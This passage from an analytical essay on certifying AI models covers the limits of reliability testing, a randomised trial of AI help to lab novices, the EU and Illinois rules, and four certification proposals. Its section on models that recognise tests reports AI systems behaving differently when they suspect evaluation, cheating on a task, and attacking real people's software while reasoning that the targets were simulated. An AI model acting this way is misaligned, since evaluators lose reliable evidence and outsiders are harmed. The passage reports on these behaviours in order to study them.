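Aircraft engineers faced a similar problem long before AI developers did. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how much testing it would take to show that software such as a flight control program is safe enough. A typical requirement was a failure probability P of one in a billion during a flight of t = 10 hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, the average time to a failure is

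μ = −t / ln(1 − P) ≈ t/P = 10¹⁰ hours

With n copies running at once, testers should expect to wait μ/n hours for the first failure:

| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A single failure gives only a rough estimate of the rate, so a convincing test would take longer still.

Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as testers find it and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. At that pace, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years, because each remaining bug causes failures less often than the one before.

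The other shortcut is redundancy. If three separately written programs vote on each answer, and each fails on one input in a million, at least two of them will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. This holds only if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and found far more simultaneous failures than independent failures would produce. Testers may not notice simultaneous failures in a good system, because if they occur once in ten million hours, a 100-year test will probably include none.

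AI developers make a similar assumption when they use one model to check another's output. Two copies of the same model are not independent, and two models trained on much of the same text may miss the same errors.

#### Does the argument apply to AI models?

Butler and Finelli made an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, showing the same reliability takes about 1.3 years. Many uses of AI models fit this exception better than flight control does, because a developer can run thousands of copies in parallel without waiting for a physical event to finish.

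By the rule of three, showing that a model fails in fewer than one in a billion conversations takes three billion conversations without a failure. A large developer might be able to run that many, but someone also has to judge the answers. If a specialist spent one minute on each, the work would take about 25,000 working years. An automated judge would be faster but would miss some failures. If it catches a share s of them, n conversations with no detected failure give an upper bound of

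p ≈ 3/(ns)

A judge that catches half the failures doubles the bound. For the rarest and strangest failures, nobody knows the share the judge catches, s, and it could be close to zero if the judge has the same blind spot as the model.

The test conversations also have to resemble real ones. Butler and Finelli assumed that the chance of failure per input stays constant, and they noted that testing would be harder still if it varied. A general model's chance of failure changes whenever people find a new use for it or an attacker finds a new method of attack.

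Other software engineers have been more optimistic about smaller claims. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Both conclusions are compatible with Butler and Finelli's argument, which concerns extremely low failure rates. Testing can show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations of a certain kind, which is worth knowing, but it cannot realistically show that a model used by hundreds of millions of people will never help cause a disaster.

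### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

Researchers can sometimes study a step towards a disaster without risking the disaster itself. Developers and governments worry that AI models could teach beginners the laboratory skills needed to make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial using harmless materials. The trial is unusual among outcome trials because participants' success with a model's help would be evidence of risk.

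The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, then worked alone in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

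The study had five tasks, and its primary endpoint was completing the three central ones: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. These represent the main steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three.

| Share completing all three tasks | With AI | Internet only |
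|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and expert forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant effect, but the data are compatible with AI raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The tasks were much harder than expected, which left too few successes to compare. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

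#### Signs of a smaller effect

The other results suggest that AI may have helped somewhat. People with AI succeeded more often at four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. But excluding people who dropped out weakens randomisation's protection against bias.

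Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the low completion rates. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They conclude that effects above 2.6 are unlikely, which is a reasonable reading of the pooled data but depends on the model's assumptions about how similar the tasks are.

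Participants' records help explain why the models did not help more. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and beginners could not easily notice the errors. People in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a delicate sample. Written biology tests, on which models can outperform experts, would not have revealed any of this.

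#### What the result says about later models

To certify that a model does not substantially help beginners, a regulator would need to set a limit on the possible effect in advance, like MASAI's 20% margin. Hong and colleagues set no such limit, and their upper bound of 2.62 would be too high for most purposes. If AI made no difference and 6.6% succeeded in each group, ruling out a doubling of the success rate with 80% power would take about 460 people per group, six times as many as the study had.

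Even a null result from a large trial would have applied only to the models tested. Those were the models of mid-2025, and they changed during the trial. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived in the final week. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. Models have improved since then, and people have had more practice using them.

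If mid-2025 models had doubled beginners' success, a regulator could reasonably have expected stronger models to help at least as much unless their safeguards prevented it. A null result doesn't support a similar prediction, because a newer model may succeed where the old ones gave the wrong DNA sequence. The trial is still useful as a baseline. Researchers could repeat its hardest step with a new model, which would cost less than repeating all eight weeks.

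### Models that recognise a test

Outcome trials and laboratory tests both assume that a system behaves the same way when nobody is studying it. This is true of an acetaminophen tablet and of a mammography program that receives only an image, though Genin and Grote noted that it may not be true of doctors. A general model's instructions describe the whole situation, so the model may infer that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

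A model that suspects a test may still behave normally. To see why the suspicion matters, let a be the share of test runs in which a model thinks it is in a test, q₁ its rate of bad behaviour in those runs, and q₀ its rate when it thinks the situation is real. The test measures

observed rate = a × q₁ + (1 − a) × q₀

while the public mostly needs to know q₀. If a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 runs and never misbehaves, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 0.3% on the observed rate. Only 40 runs provide direct evidence about q₀, so the bound on that is about 7.5%. The difference disappears if the model behaves the same way in both situations, but the test cannot establish that it does.

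#### How much behaviour changes

Recent results differ on the size and direction of the effect. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one artificial task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

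In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than when making similar decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one, in a direction that depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. Some models may therefore fail a test because they misunderstand its aim, which would make them look more dangerous than they are.

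A model can also do real damage because it mistakes a real situation for a simulation. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who were not involved in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. They advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

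Developers have some ways to measure the problem. Anthropic's researchers examine a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test and acted on that belief. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It also points out that the company said little about how the model's behaviour changed as a result, so readers cannot tell which way to adjust the safety results. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is more informative, but it is possible only after release and only for behaviour common enough to appear in ordinary records.

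### What the rules now require

The EU AI Act's separate rules for general models have applied since August 2025. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with "systemic risk" must evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and document the results. The developer must also reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the largest models exceed.

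A code of practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Developers who sign it agree to test for four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. In most cases, outside evaluators must test the model too. Acceptable methods include attacks by expert testers and trials, such as the one by Hong and colleagues, of whether a model helps people do something dangerous. The code does not require such a trial. Signing is voluntary, but developers who do not sign must still show that they comply with Article 55.

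Illinois took a different approach in a law signed in July 2026, which applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. From 1 January 2028, an independent auditor must check each developer every year, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

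The auditor's task is narrow. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes the Act as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on frameworks. Akerman, another law firm, notes that the audits check whether developers follow their own stated protocols, and that the law does not let Illinois decide which models are good or bad. According to WSGR Data Advisor, auditors will be able to see unredacted versions of the published documents, so they should be able to catch a company that skips a test it promised to run. But the developer writes the framework, so a developer that promised only weak tests could pass.

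Britain has no comparable legal requirement for testing before release. AISI tests models with developers' cooperation, and Jones reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that did not go through this testing.

### Four proposals for certification

#### Approval like a drug's

Under drug-style approval, a developer could not release a model until a regulator judged it safe and effective. Testing would move from the laboratory to small groups of users and then to large trials. The main attraction is that the developer has to produce the evidence. Under lighter rules, the public may find out about a serious flaw only after millions of people have used the model. A regulator could also refuse permission, which an Illinois auditor cannot do.

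The strongest objection to certifying general AI models the way we approve drugs is that regulators approve a drug for a particular condition at a particular dose, and a general model has no equivalent. A model can only be judged effective at a specified task. A regulator could drop effectiveness and assess only catastrophic risks, but those are what trials are worst at assessing. Supporters can fairly reply that a regulator could require adversarial tests before release instead of trials, though the process would then resemble drug approval only in requiring permission.

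#### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators began requiring them from offshore oil operators after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. For an AI model, the main claim might be that the model will not substantially help a beginner make a dangerous virus. The developer could support this by showing that the model lacks the knowledge, or that its safeguards reliably block such help. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. For example, a laboratory trial could test whether the model lacks the knowledge, and outside testers could attack the safeguards.

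This format suits general models because it can combine different kinds of evidence and makes gaps easier to see. It also lets a developer rely on limits that can be shown without statistics. If a model cannot connect to a hospital's drug pumps, for example, nobody has to estimate how often it would set one wrongly.

The strongest objection is that the developer writes the argument and wants it to succeed. A well-organised document can still omit a danger that nobody thought of, or hide a weak assumption. Suppose a model has two safeguards, and each lets through one dangerous request in 1,000. The developer might multiply the two rates and claim that only one in a million gets past both. But if the same trick defeats both safeguards, the true figure could be as high as one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli warned of the same mistake with separately written programs. Independent reviewers who are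 paid to find flaws could reduce the problem if they can run their own tests.

#### Staged release with monitoring

A developer can instead release a model to a small group, watch for harm and expand access only if the results are acceptable. This measures how people use the model in practice, and gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. It is also fast enough to repeat for each version. If a failure occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations, a first stage of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including it, but a second stage of a million would include about ten cases. If the developer chooses at random who gets access first, as the Veterans Health Administration did with GI Genius, it can also compare outcomes with and without the model.

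The strongest objection to relying on monitoring is that some harms cannot be undone. Monitoring lets failures happen while they are still few, which is acceptable for bad travel advice but not for help with a biological weapon. A developer that has published its model's weights, the numbers that define it, cannot take them back. Attackers may also behave well during the early stages, or not have access until later, so a first month without incidents is little evidence of what they will do.

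#### Certification use by use

The remaining proposal is to certify products rather than models. A regulator would approve a particular model, with fixed instructions, for a stated task and group of users, such as checking clinical officers' notes in primary care. This restores the conditions that an outcome trial needs. It also focuses effort on uses where mistakes are harmful, since low-risk uses such as writing birthday messages don't need certification.

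The strongest objection is that certifying a model for one use does not cover its other uses. Fraudsters can still use the same model that helps a clinic, and a trial in the clinic would not include them. Many approved products may also depend on the same model, so one update could invalidate all their certificates. Developers could keep old versions available for certified products, but those products would miss later improvements, including security fixes.

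These proposals are easier to defend together than as alternatives. Certifying each use separately can establish benefit, because each use has an endpoint to measure. Dangerous capabilities and resistance to attack are properties of the model, so its developer should test each version for them once, before release, and let outsiders test it too. Staged release can catch common failures that those tests missed. A safety case can set out why the remaining risk is acceptable, including any limits on who can use the model. It should also list the risks that nobody has been able to measure.

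### Matching claims to evidence

A certificate is only as good as the match between its wording and the evidence behind it.

| Claim on the certificate | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| People do better on average with this product | A randomised trial of the product in that use, with an outcome people care about as its primary endpoint | Exam scores, accuracy on stored cases, resistance to attack |
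| It does not harm any of the named groups | Results for each group, from a study large enough to detect a difference that matters | A good average result, or a small trial with no significant difference |
| It resists deliberate misuse | Repeated attacks by skilled outsiders, with a stated threat model | An outcome trial without attackers, or a period without known incidents |
| It works in a new place or with new equipment | A test on local cases, followed by monitoring | A trial somewhere else |
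| The new version is as good as the old one | Both versions run on the same cases, with new adversarial tests and a check on how users respond | The old version's trial |
| It gives beginners little help with a dangerous task | A trial of the current model without its safeguards, with an upper bound below a limit set in advance | A null result from a small trial or an older model |
| It behaves the same when nobody is testing it | Comparison of test results with records of real use | Good behaviour in tests that the model may have recognised |
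| It will cause a disaster less than once in a billion uses | No feasible test alone; strict limits on what the model can reach may support part of the claim | Any realistic number of uses without a disaster |
| The developer follows its own safety rules | An independent audit with full access to records | The developer's published framework |
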